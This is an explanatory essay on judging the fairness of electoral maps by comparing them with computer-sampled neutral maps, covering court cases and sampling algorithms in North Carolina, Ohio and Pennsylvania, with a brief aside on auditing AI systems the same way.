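# Judging fairness by comparison with sampled alternatives: from electoral maps to AI values

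## What it means to judge something against sampled alternatives

One way to judge whether a decision is fair is to compare it with decisions that someone following the same rules, but without the suspected bias, might have made. A computer generates thousands of these alternatives, and an analyst finds where the actual decision falls among them. If nearly all the alternatives produce a different result, the actual decision needs an explanation. Mathematicians and political scientists developed the method for electoral maps in the United States, where several courts have struck down maps partly based on such comparisons. Researchers now use related methods on AI systems, such as chatbots and models that score loan and job applicants.

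Each member of the US House of Representatives is elected from one district, and most states redraw their district boundaries once a decade, after the census. The same votes can produce very different numbers of seats depending on where the boundaries run. Gerrymandering means drawing boundaries to favour a party or group. The word comes from a salamander-shaped Massachusetts district of 1812 that gave an advantage to Governor Elbridge Gerry's party (GBH News, 2025). A mapmaker can pack the other side's voters into a few districts that it wins by huge margins, or crack them across many districts that it narrowly loses. The practice is thriving, and nine states had new congressional districts for the 2026 midterms after President Trump set off a round of redrawing between censuses (ABC News, *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections*, 2026).

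### Two ways to call a map unfair

A complaint that a map gives a party too few seats needs a baseline. A stated objective provides one directly, as an explicit target or score for the result. *Measuring partisan fairness*, by the mathematicians Bernstein and Walch, examines the three objectives that have mattered most in American courts.

Proportionality is the standard most people have in mind. When Bernstein and Walch ask lay audiences how many of 100 seats should go to a party with 55% of the vote, the answer is always 55. District elections rarely produce proportional results. In the 2012 and 2016 results for the 26 states with six or more districts, each extra percentage point of vote share was associated with about 2.6 extra percentage points of seat share.

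The efficiency gap, which the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos and the political scientist Eric McGhee proposed in 2014, compares wasted votes. A vote is wasted if it goes to a loser, or if it exceeds the bare majority that a winner needed. From the Republican side,

EG = (wasted Democratic votes − wasted Republican votes) ÷ all votes,

and a positive value means a Republican advantage. With equal turnout in every district the formula reduces to EG = S − 2V + ½, where S is the Republican share of seats and V the Republican share of votes. Stephanopoulos and McGhee suggested treating anything beyond 0.08 in either direction as a cause for concern. That has odd consequences. A party with 65% of the votes and 65% of the seats gets a score of −0.15, so a perfectly proportional result looks like a gerrymander against it. The score is also jumpy. Minnesota's 2016 congressional election came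 out at −0.07, inside the tolerance. Had 2,400 Democrats in two close districts switched sides, it would have been 0.18; had 3,400 Republicans in another switched, −0.19.

Partisan symmetry requires that if one party gets 65% of the seats with 52% of the votes, the other party would also get 65% of the seats with 52% of the votes. If S(V) is a party's seat share at vote share V, then S(V) = 1 − S(1 − V) for every V. Nobody observes an election at every vote share, so analysts usually assume that a swing moves all districts by the same amount. In *LULAC v. Perry* (2006), Justice Anthony Kennedy was unwilling to strike down a map over results in "a hypothetical state of affairs".

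The other approach doesn't specify the right result. A computer draws a large sample of maps, called an ensemble, under neutral rules. These rules are constraints and weights that determine which maps can appear and how often, and they leave out the factor under suspicion, which here is party. The probability distribution from which the maps are drawn is called the reference distribution. A map is an outlier if its result lies in the extreme tail of that distribution.

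### Where stated objectives go wrong

Massachusetts has nine House seats. According to WBUR (2025), it has not elected a Republican to the House since 1994, though Trump won about 36% of its vote in 2024 and Republicans have repeatedly won the governorship. Western Mass Politics & Insight's *Despite Few Local Election Day Shocks, National Results Ripple into the 413* (2026) reports that the state's voters overwhelmingly re-elected Democrats this November. Trump blames the map, saying that his party gets 40% of the vote and should therefore have 40% of the seats. The commentator Jon Keller checked the claim for Boston television and rated it false.

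Two measures seem to support the complaint. Based on the 2000 presidential vote, the Republicans' proportional share would have been three seats. Bernstein and Walch also compute the efficiency gap for that election. Republicans were a minority in every district, so all 878,502 of their votes were wasted, compared with roughly 369,000 Democratic votes. Dividing the difference by the total of 2,494,989 votes gives an efficiency gap of −0.20, which is two and a half times the size of the suggested tolerance.

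Yet no map could have done better for Republicans. Duchin, Gladkova and colleagues (2018), in *Locating the representational baseline*, took 13 statewide elections and asked how many Republican districts could be built from whole towns or precincts. They ranked these units by Republican margin per resident and added them together from the top, ignoring whether they touched, until the Republican majority ran out. If that happens before the collection has the population of a district, no Republican district is possible, because any larger collection has a worse margin. This happened in five of the 13 elections. In 2000, for example, Republicans were a substantial minority almost everywhere in the state, but George W. Bush carried only 31 of its 351 towns. The largest collection of towns with a Bush majority held 426,304 people, and a district needed more than 700,000. Every possible map therefore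 scored −0.20, including any that the Republican Party might have drawn for itself.

The impossibility does not extend to every election. Trump's share in 2016 was nearly identical to Bush's in 2000, but it varied more than twice as much from town to town, and Duchin and colleagues found that up to three districts' worth of scattered precincts had a Trump majority. For 2024, a hypothetical map in Rasmussen Reports has two districts that Trump carried by less than a point. According to Axios' *Why Mass. Democrats won't even consider nonpartisan redistricting* (2025), drawing a winnable Republican seat would take a significant partisan effort. The simulations in *Asymmetry in Political Geography and Compactness in Districting* (2021) gave Republicans 1.8 seats on average. That cannot hold for the five elections where the proof applies, so the difference must come from which votes the simulations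 used or how they treated them. A Republican governor signed the current lines into law.

Democrats in Pennsylvania have the opposite problem, because they are too concentrated. In *Political geography and representation*, Rodden and Weighill generated 50,000 maps of the state's 18 congressional districts with an algorithm that used no party data, then applied the votes from nine statewide elections to each map. In seven of the nine elections, Democrats won less than a proportional share of seats on average. With 49.65% of the two-party vote in the 2016 presidential race, they averaged 37.8% of the seats. In two elections where they had about 55% of the vote, they averaged 53% and 60% of the seats, while Republicans with a similar vote in another year averaged 77%. Many Democratic votes go to lopsided wins in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and Democratic cities such as Erie are too small to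 carry a congressional district.

Smaller districts did not fix this. Rodden and Weighill tried numbers of districts ranging from two to 220, and at 203, the size of the state House, even the most Democratic map in the ensemble gave Democrats less than a proportional share of seats in the close races of 2016. Neutral maps of Pennsylvania did no better on symmetry. When Bernstein and Walch shifted the 2016 presidential vote by half a point, enough to give Democrats a statewide majority, every one of 50,000 neutral maps still gave Republicans at least half the seats. Proportional maps of Pennsylvania exist, but someone has to draw them deliberately, using party data.

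### The five parts of the method

A comparison with sampled maps has five parts, each of which can be disputed separately. The space of permitted alternatives contains every map that satisfies the rules, which typically require equal populations, connected districts, reasonably compact shapes and few split counties. The weights set how likely each permitted map is to be drawn, and may be equal or favour compact maps. The sampler is an algorithm that draws from the permitted maps, because there are far too many to list. The statistic is a number computed for every sampled map and the map being judged, such as the seats a party would win with the votes of some past election. The threshold is the point in the tail of the statistic's distribution beyond which a map counts as an outlier.

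The sampler is the only technical part. Whether it draws correctly from a given distribution is a mathematical question with a right answer, but only if somebody has specified the distribution first. In Duke University's *Ensembles and Outliers*, Andrew Chin, Greg Herschlag and Jonathan Mattingly argue for fixing the distribution before choosing an algorithm, so that critics can challenge each separately. An algorithm that merely produces lawful maps also samples from some distribution, but one that nobody chose and that is hard to see.

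The other four parts are value judgements, though legislators have already made some of them. State law may require districts to keep towns whole, for example, without specifying how strictly. In *Free Elections in the Free State*, McWhorter and DeFord (2025) built an ensemble for New Hampshire. They gave each link between precincts a random strength, from 0 to 4 within a town and from 0 to 1 across town lines, so the algorithm tended to keep towns together. They chose 4 as a compromise between splitting fewer towns and keeping the sampler efficient. It is a sensible number, but 3 or 6 would have produced a somewhat different idea of a normal map.

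Computing the statistic requires choosing which votes to use. On the same day in 2020, New Hampshire elected a Republican governor by more than 30 points and preferred Joe Biden for president by 7. When McWhorter and DeFord tested the map for the state's five-district Executive Council, its efficiency gap leaned Republican compared with the ensemble on votes from close elections, and Democratic on votes from landslides. A different score, the gap between a party's mean and median district, leaned Republican whichever election's votes they used. Somebody has to decide which score captures the harm. The threshold for calling a map an outlier is no more objective. According to Bernstein and Walch, the supreme courts of Pennsylvania and North Carolina both accepted outlier evidence without setting a numerical threshold.

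### A map small enough to check by hand

In a small example, nine voters occupy a three-by-three square, one per cell. The cells are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. The voters in the top-left block (cells 1, 2, 4 and 5) support Party A, and the other five support Party B. The task is to divide the square into three connected districts of three cells each.

There are exactly ten ways to divide the three-by-three square into three districts. Each district is either a straight strip or an L. An L covers at most one of the square's four corners, so three Ls cannot fill the square and every plan contains a strip. If a strip runs through the middle, the other two districts must also be strips. If a strip runs along an edge, the remaining two-by-three block splits either into two more strips or, in two ways, into a pair of Ls. The four edges therefore give eight plans with Ls, and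 the all-rows and all-columns plans bring the total to ten.

| Districts | A's cells in each | Districts A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 123, 456, 789 | 2, 2, 0 | 2 |
| 147, 258, 369 | 2, 2, 0 | 2 |
| 123, 457, 689 | 2, 2, 0 | 2 |
| 147, 235, 689 | 2, 2, 0 | 2 |
| 123, 478, 569 | 2, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 147, 236, 589 | 2, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 124, 356, 789 | 3, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 145, 236, 789 | 3, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 124, 578, 369 | 3, 1, 0 | 1 |
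| 125, 478, 369 | 3, 1, 0 | 1 |

A wins two districts in four plans and one district in six. Suppose the legislature adopts the last plan in the table, which packs three of A's four voters into one district. If all ten plans are equally likely, A's single seat is the most common result, so nobody has grounds for suspicion.

Now suppose the rules allow only straight strips. Two plans remain, the rows and the columns, and A wins two districts in both. The plan that was ordinary under the earlier rule is no longer allowed, and no remaining plan gives its result. Neither rule refers to a party, and a person could sincerely defend either.

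Weighting the plans can have much the same effect without forbidding any of them. If we prefer tidy shapes, we might make each of the two strip plans four times as likely as each of the other eight. The total weight is then 16, of which 10 belongs to plans where A wins two districts. The chance of that result rises from 40% to 62.5%, so it becomes the typical outcome.

### Unusual, intended, unfair

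If the sampler works, a map's position far out in the tail shows only that the map is unusual. Few maps drawn under these rules, with these weights, give such a result on these votes.

Showing that somebody intended the result takes more than an extreme value. McWhorter and DeFord treat an extreme value as evidence about the mapmaker's intentions, which is reasonable. But the tail probability is the chance that a neutral process would produce such a map, not the chance that the mapmaker was neutral. Real mapmakers do not draw at random, and they may have had an innocent aim that the neutral rules left out. Bernstein and Walch have a good way to check this, which is to restrict the ensemble to maps that achieve the aim and repeat the comparison. In New Hampshire, for instance, the district around Hanover can extend either into the more Republican north or into the more Democratic southeast.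 McWhorter and DeFord concluded that this choice alone could not account for how far the Executive Council map departed from the ensemble. Bernstein and Walch add that once all other explanations are eliminated, only gerrymandering remains, though in practice a court can eliminate only the explanations that somebody has thought to raise.

Whether a map is unfair is a separate question from whether its result is unusual or intended. With the votes cast in 2000, every possible Massachusetts map would have produced a delegation with no Republicans, so that result was neither unusual nor designed. One can still think it unfair that a third of the voters won no seats, but that is an objection to single-member districts. A proportional map of Pennsylvania, by contrast, would be in the tail of the neutral ensemble, and its mapmakers would certainly have intended the result, yet most people would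 call it fairer than the maps in the middle. The Supreme Court accepted in *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973) that a state may draw lines with proportionality in mind. In *Davis v. Bandemer* (1986) it held that a partisan map violates the Constitution only if there is both discriminatory intent and discriminatory effect, and in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) it held that federal courts cannot decide partisan gerrymandering claims.

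Bernstein and Walch praise the outlier standard because it doesn't require people to agree on a definition of fairness first. That is true of the result, but much of the disagreement shifts to what the neutral rules should be, where a reader of the final percentage is unlikely to notice it.

### Specification and audit

So far the reference distribution has served as an audit, a check after the fact of whether a decision departs from a declared standard. It could also serve as a specification, a statement of what a system is supposed to do or value. A specification has to give guidance before there is any decision to check. Rodden and Weighill imagine a commission that picks a map at random from the neutral ensemble. The ensemble is then the specification, and the state gets whatever the ensemble usually produces. In an evenly divided Pennsylvania, that would be a rather large Republican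 advantage. They also imagine a commission that must find, within the same ensemble, a map giving half the seats for half the votes. It could do this for congressional districts by choosing from the most Democratic maps in the sample, but it would be following a stated objective that did not come from the ensemble.

An audit uses the distribution only to rule out extreme maps, so a legislature can still pick whichever ordinary map suits it best. The difference between using a distribution for an audit and using it as a specification also matters for AI. A regulator who compares a lending model with equally accurate alternatives can learn that the lender had a less harmful option, without deciding what the ideal lending model would be. But a developer who instructs an AI agent to act like a typical draw from human behaviour makes that behaviour the specification, so the agent will also copy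 its ordinary faults.

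## North Carolina and Ohio: comparing a map with thousands of neutral maps

In 2012 Democratic candidates for the US House won more than half the votes in North Carolina but only four of its 13 seats. A federal court later struck down the map for packing Black voters into two districts. The legislature drew another for 2016, under criteria that included a "Partisan Advantage" clause specifying how many seats each party should win. The clause made the legislature's intent clear, but not how much of the Republican advantage came from the district lines and how much from where Democrats live.

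Herschlag, Kang and colleagues used an ensemble of 66,544 maps to separate the two causes in *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina* (2020). They tested the two enacted maps and a third that ten retired judges, five from each party, had drawn as an exercise without looking at political data.

### From a bill to a probability distribution

The neutral rules came from House Bill 92, which passed the state House in 2015 but never became law. It would have required connected, reasonably compact districts with equal populations and few split counties, and compliance with the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The bill did not specify how to weigh these aims against each other. A sampler needs such weights because making a district more compact may require splitting another county.

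The fullest account of how the researchers set the rates is in an earlier version of the study, which Herschlag, Kang and colleagues (2018) posted under the same title. They gave every map a penalty score,

J = 3000 J_p + 2.5 J_I + 0.4 J_c + 800 J_m,

and made its probability proportional to e^(−J), so that each extra point makes a map about 2.7 times less likely. The four components are:

- J_p, for population: the square root of the summed squares of the districts' percentage deviations from the ideal size, written as fractions.
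- J_I, for shape: each district's squared perimeter divided by its area, added up. A circle scores about 12.6 and a square 16.
- J_c, for counties: a penalty that grows with the number of split counties and how deeply the lines cut them, and is very heavy for three-way splits.
- J_m, for minority voters: zero if the two districts with the largest Black populations reach 44.48% and 36.20%, the levels in the 2016 map, and positive if they fall short.

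The weights look lopsided because the components are on different scales. Shape matters a great deal despite its weight of 2.5. If one district's ratio rises from 30 to 32, J rises by 5 and the map becomes about 150 times less likely.

The researchers set these numbers themselves, since no statute specifies them. They started with every weight at zero and raised the weights one at a time until enough maps passed a test. For example, they raised the population weight until at least a quarter of the maps had population deviations below 0.5%. Then they discarded any map with a badly shaped district, a county split three ways, a population deviation above 1% or too few Black voters in the two key districts. About 16% of the maps remained, leaving 24,518 in this earlier ensemble.

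The study excluded maps with any district whose shape ratio exceeded 60, which would have ruled out both enacted maps. The worst district scored 434.65 in the 2012 map and 80.1 in the 2016 map, against 53.5 in the judges' map. The legislature could fairly object that it had never promised to draw districts as compact as those in the comparison maps. Herschlag and colleagues tested whether this mattered by removing the shape limit, and their main results barely changed.

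### Where the three maps fell

The researchers recounted real votes inside each sampled map's districts. This assumes that people vote for parties rather than candidates, so the researchers used presidential, Senate, governor's and other statewide races between 2012 and 2016 as well as the congressional ones. The table shows how many maps in the 2018 ensemble produced each result.

| Democratic seats (of 13) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
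|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 congressional votes | 0 | 0 | 89 | 2,875 | 9,455 | 9,690 | 2,288 | 121 |
| 2016 congressional votes | 1 | 162 | 6,861 | 13,510 | 3,881 | 103 | 0 | 0 |

Both enacted maps gave Democrats four seats with the 2012 votes and three with the 2016 votes. The judges' map gave them six and four, the second most common result for each election. Herschlag and colleagues write that anyone willing to accept four Democratic seats in 2012 should be equally willing to accept nine. In the larger 2020 ensemble, the enacted maps' seat counts occurred in less than 0.3% of maps with the 2012 votes and 1.1% with the 2016 votes.

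Seat counts don't show how the district lines produced the result. To examine this, the researchers ranked each map's districts from most Republican to most Democratic. With the 2012 votes, the tenth district in the 2012 map was 50.1% Democratic and the eleventh was 74.4%. In the average sampled map those districts were 57.2% and 59.5%, and in the judges' map 57.5% and 59.2%. The 2012 map had packed Democrats into the districts above this gap and spread the rest thinly across those below it. With almost no districts in between, a moderate swing in the vote changes few seats. Across nearly all the elections tested, Democrats won three seats under both enacted maps, while under the judges' map their seats went from four to six as their vote share rose from 44% to 52%.

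This evidence is strong because it draws on more than one election and more than one score. In nearly every election, the third most Democratic district in both enacted maps was more Democratic than its counterpart in all 66,544 sampled maps. The one exception was the 2016 map under the 2012 congressional votes, where that district was more Democratic in 59 of the sampled maps than in the enacted one.

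Single-number scores varied more between the two versions. On partisan bias, which measures departures from partisan symmetry, no map in the 2018 ensemble was as skewed as the 2016 map under the 2016 votes, but 6.28% of maps in the 2020 ensemble were. Although some of that difference may come from how the two versions computed the score, a court using a 5% threshold would have reached opposite verdicts. By the efficiency gap, the 2016 map was still an extreme outlier in the later version.

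### What the courts did with the evidence

Jonathan Mattingly, the senior mathematician in the group, presented an earlier version of the analysis as an expert witness in *Common Cause v. Rucho*. The lower federal court ruled that the 2016 map was a partisan gerrymander, which Herschlag and colleagues describe as the second such federal judgment in 30 years.

The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision in 2019 by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts did not dispute that the map was extreme. He wrote that the Constitution gives judges no standard for how much partisanship is too much, and that choosing one would mean choosing between rival ideas of political fairness. Justice Elena Kagan answered in dissent that sampled maps avoid that choice. Because they are drawn using the state's own criteria without partisan aims, she argued, they show how far the enacted map departs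 from what those criteria normally produce. A court could then strike down the worst outliers without deciding what the ideal result is. Roberts replied that state criteria vary from place to place and year to year, and that a constitutional limit should not depend on rules supplied by the gerrymanderers.

Kagan explained better what the evidence could establish. But Roberts was right that an ensemble of maps doesn't determine how extreme a map must be to count as unfair, and his point about who supplies the rules also applies strongly to Ohio.

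State courts were more receptive for a while. In *Common Cause v. Lewis*, also in 2019, a North Carolina court relied heavily on a related analysis by Mattingly and ordered new state legislative maps under the state constitution. In *Harper v. Lewis*, a state court required new congressional districts, and the analysis informed the redrawing. The state supreme court struck down the next round of maps in *Harper v. Hall* in 2022. After an election changed its majority, the court reheard the case and decided in April 2023 that partisan gerrymandering claims were beyond its power too.

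### How to draw a random map

Both North Carolina ensembles came from a Markov chain, a random process that makes each new map by changing the current one, in this case by moving a single precinct across a boundary. Such small changes explore the possible maps slowly, so in the 2018 version Herschlag and colleagues ran the chain for 120,000 accepted changes for every map they kept. The penalty score had no influence for the first 40,000 changes, growing influence over the next 60,000, and full influence for the last 20,000. They concede that they cannot guarantee that the resulting sample matches the distribution they specified, only that both favour the same kinds of maps.

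Recombination, or ReCom, makes much larger changes. It treats a state as a network in which every precinct is a point and neighbouring precincts have a link between them. Cannon, Duchin and colleagues (2022), in *Spanning Tree Methods for Sampling Graph Partitions*, modified it so that they could prove which distribution it samples from. Their version, reversible ReCom, repeats these steps:

1. Pick two districts at random. If they are not neighbours, keep the current map.
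2. Merge them into one region.
3. Draw a random spanning tree of the region, with every such tree equally likely. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the precincts without forming a loop.
4. Look for a link whose removal splits the tree into two pieces of equal population. If there is none, keep the current map.
5. Make the two pieces the new districts with probability 1/E, where E is the number of links that cross the new boundary. Otherwise keep the current map.

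Whenever the chain keeps the current map, that map counts again in the sample. If the rules allow small population differences, a tree may have several suitable links. An extra random rejection then keeps the probabilities correct.

A small example shows what the last step does. Eight precincts in two rows of four can be divided into two connected districts of four in only four ways: two squares, two long rows, or either of two arrangements of interlocking Ls. The whole region has 56 spanning trees, and 12 of them have no link whose removal leaves two groups of four. The other 44 are divided among the four maps as follows.

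| Plan | Spanning trees inside the two districts | Links across the boundary | Trees that produce it | Relative chance after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 | 32 | 16 |
| Two rows | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Interlocking Ls | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Interlocking Ls, mirrored | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each tree of the merged region that produces a given plan consists of a tree in each district plus one link between them, so the number of such trees is the third column times the second. Accepting the plan with probability 1/E cancels the factor for links. The plan's chance is then proportional to the product of its two districts' tree counts, so the squares come up 16 times in 19.

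The same cancellation works for any number of districts. If N(D) is the number of spanning trees in district D, the chain's long-run probability for a map with districts D₁ to D_k is proportional to

N(D₁) × N(D₂) × … × N(D_k).

Cannon and colleagues call this the spanning tree distribution. It favours compact districts because a rounded district has many links among its precincts, and therefore many ways to connect them, while a long, thin one has few. This preference depends on the size of the districts. In the three-by-three example in the previous section, every possible district has exactly one spanning tree, so all ten plans would be equally likely.

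The reversible version samples from a known distribution, but it rejects nearly all of its proposals. It accepted 0.0577% of them in Virginia and 0.0443% in Pennsylvania, compared with more than 20% for standard ReCom. The standard version is much faster because it skips the extra rejections, but for three or more districts nobody has a formula for the distribution it samples from.

Even a chain with a known target has to run for long enough. Mixing is the point at which its samples no longer depend on where it began. There is no proven upper limit on how long that takes for ReCom, so analysts start several chains from very different maps and check whether the results agree. On a seven-by-seven grid with seven districts, where a computer can list every plan, Cannon and colleagues found that a million steps reproduced the true distribution of boundary lengths almost exactly. (A separate family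 of tests compares a map only with small variations on itself and needs no mixing.)

No one has proved that ReCom can reach every map of a real state. On a six-by-six grid with 12 equal districts, two of the 80,092 possible plans have no neighbours, so a chain can't enter or leave them. Letting districts differ from the ideal size by one cell removes that problem, which is some reason to expect that it won't arise with real population tolerances.

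### How much the settings matter

Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay (2025), in *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles*, tested how much an analyst's choices can change the results. They built 315 ensembles, using 15 combinations of settings and starting maps for the congressional districts and both legislative chambers in each of seven states.

Changing the population tolerance made almost no difference, but a stronger preference for keeping counties whole had a larger effect. In North Carolina's 120-seat lower house, it changed the average number of Democratic seats by 0.74, the largest such shift in the study. Switching between versions of ReCom moved the average by about half a seat in New York's lower house. Neither change helped the same party in every state, and the effects nearly cancelled out across all the states.

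Competitiveness was different. Maps with more compact districts had larger average winning margins in almost every state, and Tapp and colleagues explain why with a short formula. Suppose Democrats have a minority V of the statewide vote, turnout is equal, and S is the share of all votes that are Democratic votes beyond the 50% needed in districts they win. The average margin above 50% is then

(0.5 − V) + 2S.

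If thin districts each stretched across the state, they would all vote much like the state as a whole, so Democrats would win none of them and S would be zero. Compact districts capture Democratic strongholds, which raises S. Favoring compact districts therefore also modestly favors safe seats.

Shifting the average by half a seat in a chamber of 120 would not make a map that is many seats from the middle look typical. It could decide a close case, because small shifts in the average have larger effects on the probability of extreme results. If the results follow a bell curve, moving its centre by half a standard deviation turns a one-in-100 result into about one in 30 or one in 400, depending on the direction. A court should therefore hesitate over a map that is just beyond a threshold under one group of settings.

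The study also shows that a large sample can contain little information. Tapp and colleagues ran reversible ReCom for a billion steps per ensemble and kept 20,000 maps from each. For the slowest-changing score in New York's lower house, those maps contained about as much information as 46 independent draws. Standard ReCom took a twentieth as many steps, and its 20,000 maps were equivalent to more than 15,000 independent draws.

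### A starting map that traps the sampler

In *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function*, Gold (2026) constructed three-district maps on square grids and proved that reversible ReCom needs an exponentially large number of steps, on average, to make its first change to them.

The construction makes every possible merger produce a region that is very hard to divide. Each merged region has two large areas joined by a long ladder, two cells wide. A third area is attached to the middle of the ladder by a single cell. No area is big enough to form half the region, even with the whole ladder added, and the third area is too small to divide when its only exit is one cell. An even split therefore has to cut through one of the two large areas and extend both pieces along the ladder side by side, one on each rail.

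A rung in the spanning tree connects the two rails and blocks this. Removing a link can eliminate one rung, so two rungs in each half of the ladder are enough to make an even split impossible. Random trees nearly always have them. If each half of the ladder is m columns long, the chance that a step changes the map is at most

(4/3) × (8/9)^(m/2)

for even m. With m = 200 the average wait is at least 98,000 steps. With m = 400 it is more than 12 billion.

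So ReCom is not guaranteed to mix quickly from every starting map. Gold also notes that the trapping maps are moderately compact, so a preference for compactness does not automatically exclude them. But the m = 400 ladder alone would use about 1,600 precincts in a very particular arrangement, and the proof does not establish how often such maps arise in practice. An analyst who started from one would notice, because the map would hardly ever change. There is also reason not to expect a chain to wander into one, because in the long run a chain enters any map as often as it leaves it. A map that is very hard to leave must therefore also be very hard to enter, unless it carries a large share of the total probability.

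A more worrying possibility is that a bottleneck keeps the chains from reaching a large group of ordinary-looking maps. Every chain would then appear to be working well while missing the same part of the distribution. Starting the chains from varied maps makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Ohio: taking the rules from the official maps

Sampling neutral maps was harder for Ohio. In 2018, voters amended the state constitution to limit the splitting of counties and cities and to forbid congressional maps passed without bipartisan support from unduly favouring a party. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled against the legislature's 2021 map and then against its 2022 replacement. The replacement was still used in the 2022 and 2024 elections, because the 2022 primary had already taken place and the US Supreme Court later vacated the ruling. A state commission unanimously adopted a third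 map in October 2025.

Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou (2026) judged all three maps this November in *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio*. They first sampled maps that met only the constitution's minimum requirements. Those maps split at least ten cities and villages, while the official ones split at most eight, so the mapmakers had apparently tried to keep municipalities together. They then added that preference to the neutral rules and adjusted its strength until the sampled maps resembled the official ones. They measured splitting partly by counting residents left outside the district that holds most of their town. Their main ensemble matches the 2025 map. A second matches the 2021 and 2022 maps, which also kept townships together, and a third preserves local boundaries better than any official map did.

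A ReCom-type sampler failed under these rules. Four chains with different starting points still gave different results after long runs. The constitution's splitting rules probably caused the failure, because standard ReCom had mixed well on Ohio's congressional districts when Tapp and colleagues ran it without them.

The researchers switched to Cycle Walk, which DeFord, Herschlag and Mattingly (2025) introduced in *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting*. It keeps a spanning tree for every district. To change the boundary between two neighbouring districts, it adds two links between their trees, which creates a loop, and then cuts the loop in two places that leave the populations balanced. The cuts may move a few precincts or a large part of a district to the other side. Other moves rearrange the tree inside one district without changing the map. A final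 step accepts or rejects each proposed change so that the samples follow the distribution the analyst chose. Because Cycle Walk mixes small and large changes, it keeps rejections manageable for more distributions than ReCom can.

In Ohio the researchers treated the county rules as preferences while the chain ran, then kept only the maps that fully complied, which for the main ensemble were 0.862% of those they checked. The four chains now gave closely matching results and together supplied 20,000 maps. The researchers applied the votes from 31 statewide elections between 2016 and 2026 to these maps.

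| Result | 2021 map | 2022 map | 2025 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats (of 15) on the 2018 governor's vote, where 7 was most common in the ensemble | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Sampled maps that treated the parties less symmetrically | 1.9% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Earlier elections in which Republican votes were unusually concentrated in the third to fifth most Democratic districts | all but two (above 98% of sampled maps) | all (above 98%) | all (above 99%) |

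Democrats won 47.92% of the two-party vote for governor in 2018, so even seven seats would have been slightly less than a proportional share. The last row is the best evidence of intent because it covers only elections whose results the mapmakers could have seen, and concerns the districts where extra Republican votes were most useful.

The 2025 map seems designed to elect ten Republicans and five Democrats, but a strong Democratic swing this November produced eight Democrats and seven Republicans. Herschlag and colleagues conclude that a large swing overcame a gerrymander, rather than that the map responds well enough to voters, and their figures support them. Democrats generally win fewer seats under the official maps than under the sampled ones when they get 42% to 48% of the vote. They win the typical eight seats under all three official maps with 52.64%, their share in the 2026 Senate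 race. They win ten under the 2025 map with 54.20%, their share in the governor's race, when nine is typical and 8.13 would be proportional. Spreading Republican voters across more districts wins the party seats in normal years but risks losing several at once in a bad one. The 2026 figures are estimates, since some counties had not yet published precinct results.

### Letting the mapmakers set the yardstick

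North Carolina's legislature could object that the sampled maps followed criteria from House Bill 92, which it had never adopted. Ohio's commission can't make a similar complaint that academics invented the rules, because the Ohio ensemble was fitted to the official maps. The sampled maps split about as many towns as the commission's own map and have similarly compact districts.

But it also gives the mapmakers some control over the test. The 2025 map left more township residents outside their township's main district than the two earlier maps did, so the ensemble fitted to it gives no weight to keeping townships whole. The commission may have stopped caring about townships, or it may have cut through them to reach particular voters, in which case the researchers have mistaken a side effect of gerrymandering for a neutral policy. We can't tell which from the maps alone. Roberts raised this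 problem in *Rucho*, and it is more serious here because the rules come from the maps under suspicion.

The commission's control has limits because the researchers matched statewide totals, such as the number of towns split, and let the sampler choose which towns. To exploit this, a mapmaker would need a neutral-sounding total that carried a partisan advantage, and incumbent protection might be one. If the sitting members won their seats under a gerrymandered map, an ensemble that keeps them in separate districts could reproduce much of the old gerrymander and make the new one look normal. Somebody still has to decide which of the mapmakers' habits count as nonpartisan. North Carolina's "Partisan Advantage" clause was easy to exclude because the legislature stated its purpose openly, which few legislatures will do again.

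Ohio offers two checks on the fitted baseline. First, the official maps were outliers in all three of the researchers' ensembles, including the one that protects towns and townships better than the commission did. The second check uses 104 maps drawn by members of the public rather than by the commission or the researchers. Some were extreme, including one that gave Republicans all 15 seats based on the 2020 presidential vote, and most were less compact than the sampled maps. Yet when the districts in each map were ranked, the public maps' median results were close to the ensemble's at most ranks.

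In this case, the choice of ensemble made little difference. It may matter more elsewhere, as Herschlag and colleagues acknowledge from their earlier work as expert witnesses. It is sensible to report both a fitted ensemble and one based only on the written law. If a map is ordinary in the first but extreme in the second, the analyst can add the mapmakers' preferences to the second one by one to find which accounts for the difference. A court can then ask what that preference was for.

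A legislature could consult the ensemble while drawing its map and aim for the most favourable result that still counts as normal. The North Carolina researchers, Herschlag and colleagues, advise against this use, which they call "a far more dangerous application" than checking a finished map.

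## Pennsylvania: testing a map by making small random changes to it

Republicans controlled Pennsylvania's legislature and governorship when the state adopted its 2011 congressional map. The next year, Democratic candidates won 50.2% of the votes for the US House but only five of the 18 seats. Geography could explain part of the shortfall, since Democrats also tended to win less than a proportional share of seats on the neutral maps that Rodden and Weighill generated. An analyst would normally estimate how much geography explains by comparing the map with an ensemble, which usually means running a Markov chain until it has mixed.

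Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, proposed a test that works even if the chain never mixes. The analyst starts from the enacted map, makes a long series of small random changes and counts how many of the resulting maps are as biased as the original. If a mapmaker has placed every boundary to gain a little more advantage, moving precincts at random will almost always reduce that advantage. Random changes to an ordinary map should increase its bias as well as reduce it.

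### A trillion small changes

For Pennsylvania, Chikina and colleagues divided the state into 9,060 precincts and repeated these steps:

1. List every way of moving one precinct on a district boundary into a neighbouring district, and pick one at random.
2. Make the move if the result is a valid map. Otherwise keep the current map and count it again.
3. Compute the statistic for the map and compare it with the enacted map's.

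Maps with long, winding boundaries allow more moves than tidy ones. To compensate, the chain pauses at random, more often on maps that allow few moves. This makes the uniform distribution stationary, meaning that if the starting map is equally likely to be any valid map, so is the map after one step of the chain.

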